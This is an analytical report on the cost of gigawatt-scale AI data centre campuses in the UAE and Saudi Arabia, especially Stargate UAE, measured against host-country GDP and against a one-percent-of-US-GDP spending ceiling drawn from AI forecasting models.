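# Gigawatt AI campuses in the Gulf states: their cost relative to national GDP and to spending ceilings set in US GDP

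## What the spending ceiling says and how a campus is measured against GDP

Since May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have announced AI data centre projects of one to six gigawatts. AI data centres hold specialised chips that train AI models and run them for users. Developers usually state a data centre's size as electric power, and one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The biggest Emirati project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, planned at 5 GW. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus's first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and other users. The Saudi counterpart is the 6 GW programme of Humain, an AI company that the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, founded in May 2025. Gulf states built these state-owned investment funds mainly from oil and gas income.

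AI campuses are groups of data centre buildings that share a site, power and networks. Each gigawatt costs tens of billions of dollars, so these campuses are large relative to the gross domestic product (GDP) of the economies around them. GDP is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. Some forecasters of AI progress assume an upper limit on what anyone will pay for the largest training run, the single long computation that produces a new AI model. They usually put this spending ceiling at one percent of US GDP. A Gulf state that has a large fund and is willing to commit a big share of its own GDP to one site looks like it could exceed that ceiling.

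### Where the ceiling comes from

The best-known version of the ceiling is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a long draft by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate when someone could first afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of important tasks and so brings major social and economic change. She labelled the draft a work in progress that did not represent the foundation's institutional view.

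The model compares the amount of computation that training such an AI might take with the amount the biggest spender could buy in a given year. Computation here means a count of basic arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The amount someone can buy is the money spent on the run multiplied by the FLOP that a dollar buys, and it rests on these inputs:

- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars.
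- Spending on the most expensive run doubles every two years after that.
- A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending levels off at one percent of "frontier GDP" and then grows only as fast as that GDP, about 3 percent a year.

The last input greatly affects the pace. While spending is still doubling every two years, the largest affordable run grows by a factor of 2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5), or about 1.87, each year. Once spending reaches the ceiling, the factor falls to 1.03 × 2^(1/2.5), or about 1.36. On the model's numbers, a state that could spend two percent of frontier GDP instead of one would then be able to afford a run of any given size roughly 2.3 years before a buyer who stopped at the ceiling, and each further doubling of its spending would gain it about the same again.

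However, spending would not reach today's ceiling of roughly $320 billion, close to one percent of US GDP, until about 2042. Getting there from $1 billion takes about eight and a third doublings at two years each. Growth in the ceiling itself delays the date by a year or two, while inflation since 2020 brings it forward by several months, because the $1 billion is in 2020 dollars and so is worth more in today's money. Some summaries of the model give a doubling time of 2.5 years. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a post comparing Cotra's inputs with other forecasts, tentatively attributes the difference to a two-year doubling time up to 2040, followed by a slowdown as spending nears the ceiling.

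The ceiling depends on "frontier GDP", the GDP of the largest national economy, whichever country that is. In 2026 that is the United States by a wide margin. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) gives US GDP as $32.64 trillion and China's as $21.55 trillion, at market exchange rates. If China's economy became the larger one, the ceiling would be based on China's GDP. It would never be based on a Gulf state's GDP, so a campus can be enormous relative to its host's GDP and still cost well below the ceiling.

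### The reasons for one percent, and the objections

Cotra based the figure mainly on precedent. Governments have occasionally put a noticeable share of national output into a single technical project, with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme usually cited as examples. Scott Alexander made this comparison in a 2022 review of the draft, part of which appears on the wiki page *Manhattan Project*. At its height the bomb project took about 0.5 percent of US GDP, which Alexander put at $100 billion in 2022 dollars. He also read the two-year doubling time as implying a training run of about $100 billion in 2040, though strict doubling from $1 billion gives closer to $180 billion. One percent is already a generous limit, since it is about double the share that the United States spent on the bomb in the peak year, during a world war.

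Cotra chose a country's GDP as the yardstick partly for convenience. When a reader questioned tying the limit to the largest country, Cotra replied that GDP offered more reference points, but was "pretty uncertain" about it. One could instead estimate the surplus that a transformative model would create for the world, guess what portion the firm that trained it could keep, and work back to the sum a rational firm would invest, which need not be one percent of any country's GDP.

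In another exchange about the draft, a commenter pointed out that a rich backer might pay for an AI project from an "altruism" or "exploration" budget, without expecting to earn the money back on schedule, and could then spend more than a commercial case would justify. The respondent agreed that this could happen but guessed that underspending would be more common, because transformative AI could be so profitable that the rational sum is huge, and firms may lack the capital to spend it. Both points apply fairly well to a Gulf sovereign wealth fund, which can take a loss for reasons of national strategy and has its own capital.

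A different objection, raised by one critic of the ceiling, is that a large government could spend one percent of its GDP and also press Nvidia, or a domestic chipmaker, to sell at close to cost. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, sells them far above their manufacturing cost, so the same dollars would then buy many times more computation. This seems a fair point about the US or Chinese government, but it applies much less to a Gulf buyer. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a chip industry to pressure, so their campuses have to be priced at market rates.

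*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* also disputes the use of the Manhattan and Apollo projects as anchors for spending as late as 2100. It questions the assumption that everyone can see the incentive to build a transformative model, and treats that assumption as an upper bound. The post considers the starting sum of $1 billion in 2025 too high and settles, "somewhat arbitrarily", on $650 million, halfway between $1 billion and a more conservative $300 million that Cotra had also given. A forecasting tournament held between June and October 2022, with 80 experienced forecasters and 89 specialists, produced far lower forecasts, with a median of about $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024 and a doubling time of more than eight years. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. If its forecasts were right, projects of several gigawatts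 would make little sense.

Cotra has since revised the forecast, mainly its dates. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. The main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of cheaper kinds of training, and faster progress than expected. A higher spending ceiling was not one of them, and the update gives the need for massive investment as a reason for longer timelines. Her later estimates are earlier still, with even odds by 2031 or 2032, but for a weaker milestone than the 2020 draft's. On that draft's spending path, the largest training run in 2031 costs $8 billion in 2020 dollars, about 3 percent of the ceiling. The ceiling therefore matters less to the forecast as the dates move closer. It matters most to people who think AI will need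 far more computation than will be available in the early 2030s.

Other writers explicitly tie the limit to the United States. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* asks what a national AI programme might look like after the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. In the scenario it describes, the US government would start a project that pools the private sector's computing resources and brings total investment in computing to about the same fraction of US GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo reached at its peak. Cotra's ceiling applies to the computation used in one training run, whereas Epoch AI counts total investment in computing. A Gulf campus gives very different results on the two measures.

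### The five economies

The table gives nominal GDP for 2026, converted to dollars at market exchange rates, and growth forecasts for the four Gulf states. These figures come from the October 2026 edition of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*. The last column uses a working estimate of $38 billion for a 1 GW campus, based on Stargate UAE.

| Country | Nominal GDP, 2026 | Real growth, 2026 | Real growth, 2027 | A $38 billion campus as a share of GDP |
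|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | $661 billion | −3.9% | +7.7% | 5.7% |
| Saudi Arabia | $1,343 billion | −3.3% | +7.9% | 2.8% |
| Qatar | $203 billion | −15.6% | +18.8% | 18.7% |
| Kuwait | $147 billion | −16.7% | +17.1% | 25.9% |
| United States | $32,642 billion | — | — | 0.12% |

The contractions result from the 2026 Iran war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most Gulf oil and gas. *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the IMF cut its outlook for the Gulf economies as a whole by 6.8 percentage points. The damage is very uneven. The IMF expects Saudi Arabia to suffer less because it has more varied export routes, according to *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (IANS, 2026). Oman is the only one of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states that the IMF expects to grow in 2026,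 by 4.1 percent (Gulam, 2026, *Oman economy to grow 4.1% as Gulf faces contraction*).

These forecasts have changed a lot since April, when the Fund expected Kuwait's economy to shrink by 0.6 percent and Qatar's by 8.6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026). The strong rebound forecast for 2027 depends on the strait starting to reopen in March of that year and conditions being close to normal by October. Shipping had already picked up once before the forecast came out, but Gulf crude exports, which averaged 88 percent of their pre-war level in September, fell back before the end of that month, Gulam reported. On 18 November Arab News' *IMF raises Qatar's 2026 GDP forecast, sees 14.5% contraction* (2026) reported a slightly better forecast for Qatar, after output in the third quarter was 11.8 percent lower than a year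 earlier, compared with 15.7 percent lower in the second. Qatar's activity outside oil and gas grew by about 3 percent in the first half of the year, so the slump is concentrated in the industry that supplies the state's investment money.

Saudi Arabia's nominal GDP seems to be rising while its real output falls. Nominal GDP includes price changes, and the IMF assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel for 2026. Compared with the World Bank's 2025 figure of $1,277 billion, Saudi nominal GDP rises by about 5 percent in 2026, while real output falls by 3.3 percent. On the same comparison, Qatar's nominal GDP falls by about 6 percent, much less than its real output. These comparisons are rough because the IMF's and World Bank's figures do not match exactly. Nominal GDP is the relevant measure for pricing a campus because chips have to be paid for in dollars at current prices.

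### What a share of host GDP does and does not measure

In this report, a campus's host-GDP share is its capital cost, the one-time cost of building and equipping it, divided by one year of the host country's GDP. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would cost $190 billion, or 29 percent of UAE GDP. Humain's 6 GW would cost $228 billion, or 17 percent of Saudi GDP. For several reasons, these shares don't measure the portion of national income that each country is giving up for AI.

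GDP measures output per year, while the cost of a campus is a total that accumulates over construction. If the 5 GW in Abu Dhabi took five years to build at an even pace, spending would run at $38 billion a year, or 5.7 percent of current UAE GDP. If it took ten years, annual spending would be half that. The host-GDP share is 29 percent in both cases.

Most of the money also leaves the country. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. When a company in Abu Dhabi buys $20 billion of chips from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $20 billion, so GDP does not change. If two thirds of a $38 billion campus is imported equipment, only about $13 billion of the spending could count toward the host's GDP, through work such as construction and engineering, and less if the builders also import steel and turbines. After opening, the campus adds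 to GDP through what its users pay, minus the cost of inputs bought from others. The UAE economy therefore does not have to produce the chips in place of something else.

The burden depends on who pays and where the money comes from. OpenAI or another tenant may cover much of the cost through rent, and lenders may finance it until the rent comes in. A sovereign wealth fund can sell foreign shares to buy chips. This exchanges one asset for another and need not use any of that year's national income, although the fund is poorer if the chips lose value faster than the shares would have. A fund's assets build up over decades, and GDP is a poor guide to their size or to how quickly the fund can turn them into cash.

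A campus's share of host-country GDP can also change when its cost doesn't. A $38 billion campus would have been 17.6 percent of Qatar's GDP in 2025 and is 18.7 percent in 2026 because Qatar's GDP fell. The share is therefore useful for conveying size and comparing projects, but it is a poor guide to whether a country can afford a campus.

### The size at which a site reaches the ceiling

One way to compare a campus with the ceiling is to take everything that it costs to build and ask whether the total reaches one percent of US GDP. On the IMF's figure for 2026 one percent is $326 billion, and on the World Bank's figure for 2025 it is $308 billion. With a round $320 billion, the sum is

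$320 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW ≈ 8.4 GW.

The threshold is 8.1 GW using the World Bank's GDP figure and 8.6 GW using the IMF's. It depends much more on the cost per gigawatt, and would be 10.7 GW at $30 billion and 6.4 GW at $50 billion. The calculation assumes that every gigawatt costs the same, and that the campus and the cost estimate count gigawatts in the same way. Some announced capacities include power for cooling and losses, while others include only IT power, the electricity available to the computers.

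By this test, neither announced programme reaches the ceiling. The 5 GW in Abu Dhabi comes to 59 percent of it, and Humain's 6 GW would come to 71 percent even if all of it were on one site. A single expansion could take either programme over the ceiling. The remaining gap is much larger relative to the host country's GDP. A site costing $320 billion would equal almost half of UAE GDP, nearly a quarter of Saudi GDP, more than one and a half times Qatar's GDP and more than twice Kuwait's.

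This comparison overstates the scale of the campuses in one respect. The Manhattan Project's 0.5 percent was spending in its peak year alone, while an 8.4 GW campus would take several years to build. Spread over four years, $320 billion is $80 billion a year, or about 0.25 percent of US GDP. To match the Manhattan Project's peak year as a share of US GDP, a Gulf state would have to spend about $160 billion at one site in one year.

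### What a training run on a campus costs

The ceiling in Cotra's model limits the cost of a training run, and a run does not use up a campus. The chips are still there when it ends, and the owner can use them for the next model or rent them out. The run should therefore bear only the portion of the capital cost that it consumes, plus its electricity. This is the run cost:

run cost = capital cost × (days of the run ÷ days in the campus's working life) + electricity.

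If a 1 GW campus costing $38 billion is written off evenly over four years, or 1,460 days, a run that occupies all of it for 100 days has a capital cost of $38 billion × 100 ÷ 1,460, or $2.6 billion. The run also uses 2.4 million megawatt-hours of electricity over its 2,400 hours, which costs $120 million at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour. The total is about $2.7 billion. A run at the $320 billion ceiling would need about 118 such campuses running together for the same 100 days. Building them would cost around $4.5 trillion, nearly seven times the GDP of the UAE and about 14 percent of US GDP.

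Some of the assumptions behind this estimate could change it by a factor of two or more. Chips may lose their value faster than a four-year write-off implies. If the owner wrote off the campus over two years, the run would cost $5.3 billion, and reaching the ceiling would take about 60 campuses. Buildings and power plants last much longer than four years, which lowers the cost of a run. With the four-year write-off, a full-year run on the same campus would cost just under $10 billion, and reaching the ceiling would take about 32 campuses. Doubling the price of electricity adds only $120 million to a 100-day run. The estimate also leaves out staff, data and the smaller experiments that come before a final run. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* describes Cotra as first estimating a company's spending on the whole project and then working out how much of it goes on the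 final run.

Under the formula, the two tests give nearly the same threshold if a single run lasts the full four years and leaves the chips worthless. The run would then consume the entire capital cost, and about 8.4 GW would reach the ceiling, or slightly less with electricity included. Nobody trains models that way, and a 100-day run uses up about 7 percent of the campus's capital cost, which raises the threshold to about 118 GW. A claim that a Gulf project "exceeds one percent of US GDP" could therefore be true of its site cost but wrong by a factor of ten or more about its training runs.

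A 100-day run on every chip at the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would cost about $13.6 billion, or 4 percent of the ceiling, while the site itself would cost 59 percent. The spending path in Cotra's 2020 draft, adjusted for inflation, reaches $2.7 billion, the cost of a 1 GW run, in about 2027 and $13.6 billion in the early 2030s. A Gulf campus that opened in those years and used all its chips for one model would be roughly on that path, which has spending doubling for about ten more years before it reaches the ceiling.

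## Stargate UAE: the cost of the first gigawatt

Published estimates of Stargate UAE's cost run from the $20 billion range to about $38 billion, partly because people count a gigawatt differently. The partners do not appear to have published a budget.

### Who builds it, owns the chips and uses them

Six companies announced the project on 22 May 2025, a week after the US and Emirati presidents unveiled the larger campus. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), G42 builds the cluster and OpenAI operates it with Oracle, a US company that rents out computing power. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the network and security equipment. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, partners with OpenAI and Oracle in the American Stargate venture, but the announcement lists no specific task for it in Abu Dhabi.

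Khazna Data Centres, a subsidiary of G42, is developing the site. Khazna's other backers are MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor, and the US private equity firm Silver Lake, as Chen reported in *Khazna data centre financing secures $2.62bn for expansion* (2025). G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, has a stake in G42, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Khazna is therefore close to the state but not wholly owned by it.

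The ownership of the chips is less clear. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its database of large data centres, lists G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user. In November 2025 the US government authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips (Kamel, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 had the chips it needed for the first phase.

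However, 35,000 chips would not fill 200 MW, the planned size of that phase. The research firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. On that basis, The Times of Israel estimated that the first 200 MW would hold about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would draw only 68 MW. The total might be twice that if the American authorisation counts units rather than processors, because Nvidia's previous system, the GB200, combined two processors in one unit. Even then the chips would draw only about 136 MW, so either the first phase will open partly empty or another company will bring some of the chips.

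Oracle or another American cloud company seems the most likely source of the rest. In May 2025, *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) described an agreement that let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42 and the remainder to US companies. G42's use of the campus is also restricted, because the US and UAE governments reserved its computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Even where G42 owns the chips, it is closer to a landlord than to an AI developer with a gigawatt of its own.

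### Two prices for one gigawatt

Early forecasts in spring 2025 put the cost in the $20 billion range. In January 2026 Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, raised this to "more than $30 billion", as Cabral reported in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026). The article applied the figure to a "5-gigawatt Stargate UAE", which confuses the 1 GW cluster with the 5 GW campus. For 5 GW, $30 billion would be $6 billion per gigawatt, which on most estimates would not cover the buildings, even without chips. The figure makes much more sense as the price of the first gigawatt. Reuters used it that way in September 2026, describing Stargate UAE as a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster in a story The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

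Epoch AI puts the cost at $37.9 billion for 1,000 MW of IT power, including $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers multiply a site's IT power by a standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, rather than adding up contracts or invoices. Where satellite images show the cooling equipment, they estimate how much heat it can remove and convert that into IT power. Where they know the number of chips, they multiply it by the power each one draws in its server and add 14 percent for other IT equipment.

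Epoch AI lists Stargate UAE's cooling type as unknown, and the latest image shows construction started on only two of the buildings. The 1,000 MW figure therefore comes mostly from the companies' announcements, and the cost is that capacity multiplied by an industry average. The resulting $37.9 billion is a reasonable estimate of what a gigawatt of this kind usually costs, but it is not independent evidence of what G42 is paying.

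The standard cost has two parts, which Epoch AI applies to every site.

| Part of the cost | 1 GW of IT power | First 200 MW | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | $26 billion | $5.2 billion | 68% |
| Buildings, land and utility works | $12 billion | $2.4 billion | 32% |
| Total | $38 billion | $7.6 billion | 100% |

The first part of Epoch AI's breakdown covers whole servers, including memory and ordinary processors, and the network that connects them, with no separate figure for chips. With about 100,000 chips in the first 200 MW, this part comes to roughly $52,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the other server hardware and the network.

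Power equipment is not listed separately either. The $12 billion includes electrical and cooling equipment in the buildings and the substations that connect the site to the grid, but probably not power stations. In a more detailed model of a typical American data centre, Epoch AI assumes that all the electricity comes from the grid and warns that on-site generation would likely raise the cost of the facility. The Abu Dhabi campus is to run on nuclear, solar and gas power. If G42 or its partners have to pay for new plants, the full cost of the first gigawatt will exceed $38 billion, unless the plants' owners recover the money through electricity prices.

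That model also takes its building costs from an index for major US markets, with 7 to 10 percent added for liquid cooling. Labour and land in Abu Dhabi may well be cheaper, but blast-resistant concrete and other protection against air attack, which Emirati officials began considering after the Iran war, would raise costs. It's hard to say which effect is larger. Both affect building costs, which are the smaller part of the total, so a 20 percent error in them would change the total by only about 6 percent.

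### Why the figures differ

The $30 billion and $37.9 billion figures probably differ because they count different kinds of power. Epoch AI's $37.9 billion is for a gigawatt of IT power, and by default it assumes that a site's total power is 1.2 times its IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for everyone else. If the announced gigawatt is the site's total power, only about 710 to 830 MW would reach the computers, and the same method would give a cost of $27 billion to $32 billion. Epoch AI also gives a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, the same figure Reuters used. The launch announcement mentions only a "1-gigawatt compute cluster", which could mean either IT power or total power.

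Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out the 14 percent for other IT equipment. Dividing by 1.14 to include that equipment's power gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt, so Epoch AI's later figure of $38 billion reflects a change of unit and does not mean that data centres became cheaper.

The official figure may also be less precise. Al Olama said "more than" $30 billion, which is consistent with $37.9 billion. If Reuters took its round number from the same source, the two estimates may not conflict.

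Lower prices are a weaker explanation. Cheaper construction alone would close the gap only if the buildings and utility works cost about $4 billion instead of $12 billion. A discount on servers would close it only if G42 paid 30 percent less than Epoch AI assumes, and nothing suggests that Nvidia gives Gulf buyers such terms. The $30 billion probably includes the servers, since it is two and a half times what Epoch AI expects the buildings to cost.

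The $38 billion figure is better for comparing Stargate UAE with other sites because its definition is known. It seems plausible that the UAE will actually spend between $27 billion and $38 billion, or more if the project includes new power plants.

A one-gigawatt campus also gets more computing power the later its owner installs the chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in multiples of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and expects the equivalent of 253,000 H100s in the first 200 MW and 2.02 million in the full gigawatt. The other 800 MW would therefore have about 75 percent more computing power per megawatt than the first 200 MW. Because Epoch AI assumes the same price per watt for every generation of chip, its estimated cost per H100-equivalent falls from about $30,000 in the first 200 MW to $17,000 in the other 800 MW.

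### Who pays

None of the partners seems to have said how they will split the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments", meaning the cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in Stargate data centres in the United States. It mentions no capital from OpenAI for the Abu Dhabi site. That omission and G42's role as builder and likely chip owner suggest that Emirati companies and their lenders will put up most of the money at first, while Oracle or other American companies will pay for any chips they bring.

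Some of the lending may already be in place, because Khazna obtained a ten-year credit facility of $2.62 billion from two Abu Dhabi banks in September 2025. Zawya reported that the loan was for Khazna's expansion in the UAE and abroad, and the company had several other data centres under way, so Stargate UAE may get only part of it or none. The full loan would be close to the $2.4 billion that Epoch AI's method gives for the buildings and utility works of the first 200 MW, but it would cover only 7 percent of $37.9 billion.

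The users should then repay the owners through rent. For a typical 1 GW site in the United States, Epoch AI puts the yearly cost at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion. Most of this is the cost of recovering the capital with a return. Each year, Epoch AI counts 24 percent of the $26 billion price of servers and networks and 13 percent of the $12 billion price of buildings, for a total of about $7.8 billion. The annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A tenant that took the whole cluster would have to pay an amount in this range for the owners to break even.

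Cheap energy, often cited as the Gulf's main attraction, lowers the cost only slightly. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a gigawatt site uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year, so halving the electricity price would save about $0.3 billion a year. Cheap capital could matter more. Patel and colleagues argue that Gulf investors have a much lower cost of capital than US hyperscalers. Cutting the interest rate on $38 billion of debt by one percentage point would save $380 million in the first year, and less as the owners repay the debt.

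The owners would collect rent, but they would still lose money if the tenant left early or newer chips made the old ones hard to rent out. The owners may not remain Emirati. In September 2026, The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* relayed a Bloomberg report that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American firms. After such a sale, much of the capital at risk in Abu Dhabi would be American.

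### Construction up to December 2026

According to Epoch AI, workers began clearing land for the first two buildings on 9 June 2025. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* reported that by mid-October G42 had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and received the first mechanical systems. Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, set a target of finishing the whole cluster in three years, by October 2028. He also said "the first operational campus" would take 18 to 24 months to build, which would mean completion between April and October 2027, counting from October 2025. A G42 representative said the company was still on course for "planned 2026 delivery" of the first 200 MW, so Al Naqbi's estimate may cover more than those 200 MW.

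Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from 16 November 2025, shows two partly constructed buildings and no clear sign of any others. Three weeks later Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, told a conference that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. He said more than 5,000 workers were on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, Kamel reported.

Stargate UAE had not opened by the end of the third quarter of 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) had already given a vaguer date, "before the end of this year". By then the Iran war had begun, and Iran's armed forces had named the campus as a potential target. In September G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, while two people familiar with the project expected the first phase to go ahead with some changes to protect it from air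 attack. On 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42 still expected to start the first 200 MW in 2026 but had given no specific date.

Epoch AI projects that the first two buildings will be running by 1 December 2026. It bases this on a comparison with a 100 MW data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, another emirate. That project fell more than a year behind schedule, and MEED reports that its initial phase is due to be completed in December 2026. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expects both sites to be ready at about the same time. A further delay in Ajman would weaken the case for the Abu Dhabi date.

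G42 and its partners do not appear to have announced an opening by early December 2026. Epoch AI's entry, last updated on 18 November, lists the site as under construction with 0 MW running. Epoch had no image of the site from the past year, so the zero probably reflects the projected opening date of 1 December more than any observation. For the same reason, that projection is not evidence that the computers have started. The first phase may be nearly finished or still months from completion.

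The date for the full gigawatt is less certain. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, eight more buildings of 100 MW each start together in December 2025, take a year and a half like the first two, and bring the site to 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Its median estimate, which allows for staggered starts, is January 2028, nine months before Khazna's target. In both cases, construction of the other buildings starts soon after the November 2025 image, before the war. If it started only in December 2026, the optimistic schedule would end in mid-2028, and staggered starts would delay completion towards the end of that year or into 2029. Even that would not be unusually slow, since the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from one year to 3.6 years among the large American data centres that Epoch AI examined in 2025.

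Acquiring the chips could take longer than constructing the buildings. Epoch AI interprets the reported export agreements as letting G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year, about enough GB300s for 200 MW. At that rate, filling the full gigawatt would take five years. It could take less time if American companies brought chips from their own allocations, or if later chips drew more power each, because the site would then need fewer of them.

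### The cost as a share of GDP

If the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE costs $30 billion instead of $37.9 billion, its cost falls from 5.7 to 4.5 percent of the UAE's GDP. The first 200 MW alone costs 1.1 percent of the UAE's GDP. At either price, the full gigawatt costs about 0.1 percent of US GDP, roughly a tenth of the ceiling.

The table spreads each estimate evenly over the time from land clearing in June 2025 to completion, and holds GDP at its 2026 level.

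| Spending pattern | Yearly share of UAE GDP at $30 billion | Yearly share of UAE GDP at $37.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All in one year | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Evenly until January 2028 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Evenly until October 2028 (Khazna's target) | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Actual spending will be less even, because servers make up two thirds of the cost and owners buy them late. Epoch AI generally assumes that chips go into service about three months after their sale. On its schedule, $7.6 billion of capacity opens in the first 18 months and the remaining $30.3 billion in the next 13. Owners will have spent some of this money earlier, on foundations and long-lead equipment, but the servers for the last 800 MW would cost about $21 billion. If G42 bought all of them in 2027, it would spend 3.1 percent of the UAE's GDP on imported equipment that year.

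Loans would shift the burden to later years, when the cluster is earning rent. If the cluster cost $8.5 billion a year, Epoch AI's figure for the United States, the owners would need annual income equal to 1.3 percent of UAE GDP to cover their costs. A paying tenant would bring that money in from abroad, but without one the owners would still have to cover the capital charges, about nine tenths of the total, even with the computers idle.

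## The five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus and its redesign after the Iranian attacks

Stargate UAE is one fifth of a planned 5 GW campus of AI data centres. President Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the plan for the site of ten square miles (26 square kilometres) on 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce said American cloud companies could use the campus to serve nearly half of the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, gave a similar reason for its size at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying that serving the region would take at least 5 GW of data centres, according to PE Media Network's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix*. Both descriptions suggest a campus more for running AI models near their users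 than for training one very large model.

### The price of five gigawatts

The partners do not appear to have published a budget or a completion date for the whole campus. It would cost $150 billion at the official price of $30 billion per gigawatt, or $190 billion at Epoch AI's price. These sums equal 23 to 29 percent of the UAE's 2026 GDP and about 0.5 to 0.6 percent of US GDP. When the two presidents announced the campus, the UAE's GDP was only about $550 billion, and the same sums would have been 27 to 35 percent of it.

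Multiplying by five assumes that the later gigawatts will cost as much as the first. Whether they do depends mainly on the chips, specifically on the price of a server divided by the power it draws. If a new server costs twice as much as the old one and also draws twice the power, a gigawatt of them costs the same as before. Epoch AI assumes that price and power will rise in proportion, so its flat price is weak evidence of what a gigawatt will cost in 2030.

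Nvidia could raise its prices where electricity is scarce, because buyers there should be willing to pay more for a chip that does more work per watt. Competition could push prices down. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (October 2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with several companies, including AMD, a rival chipmaker, and Google, which designs its own AI chips. The later gigawatts may therefore not all use Nvidia's products.

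Servers and networks make up $26 billion of Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt. If this equipment cost a quarter more per gigawatt for the last 4 GW, the campus would cost $216 billion, or 33 percent of UAE GDP. If it cost a quarter less, the campus would cost $164 billion, or 25 percent of GDP. Even the higher figure is about two thirds of the spending ceiling.

The capital cost of $190 billion covers only the first set of servers, and replacing them could matter more than either change. If G42 and its partners opened one gigawatt a year and servers lasted four years, they would have to replace the first gigawatt's servers while equipping the fifth. Replacing servers across all 5 GW would then cost about $32.5 billion a year, or 4.9 percent of UAE GDP, for as long as the campus stayed open.

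### Electricity for the campus

At a steady load of 5 GW, the campus would use 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. The UAE used 173 TWh in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030*, so the campus's use would be equal to about a quarter of national demand that year. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives the same proportion.

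If the 5 GW covers only IT equipment, cooling and losses add to it and the share is higher. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a newswire article, adds 18 percent for them, which gives 5.9 GW and about 52 TWh a year, or 30 percent of demand. Both calculations assume that every computer runs at full load all year. At 70 percent of full load, the 52 TWh falls to about 36 TWh, or 21 percent of demand.

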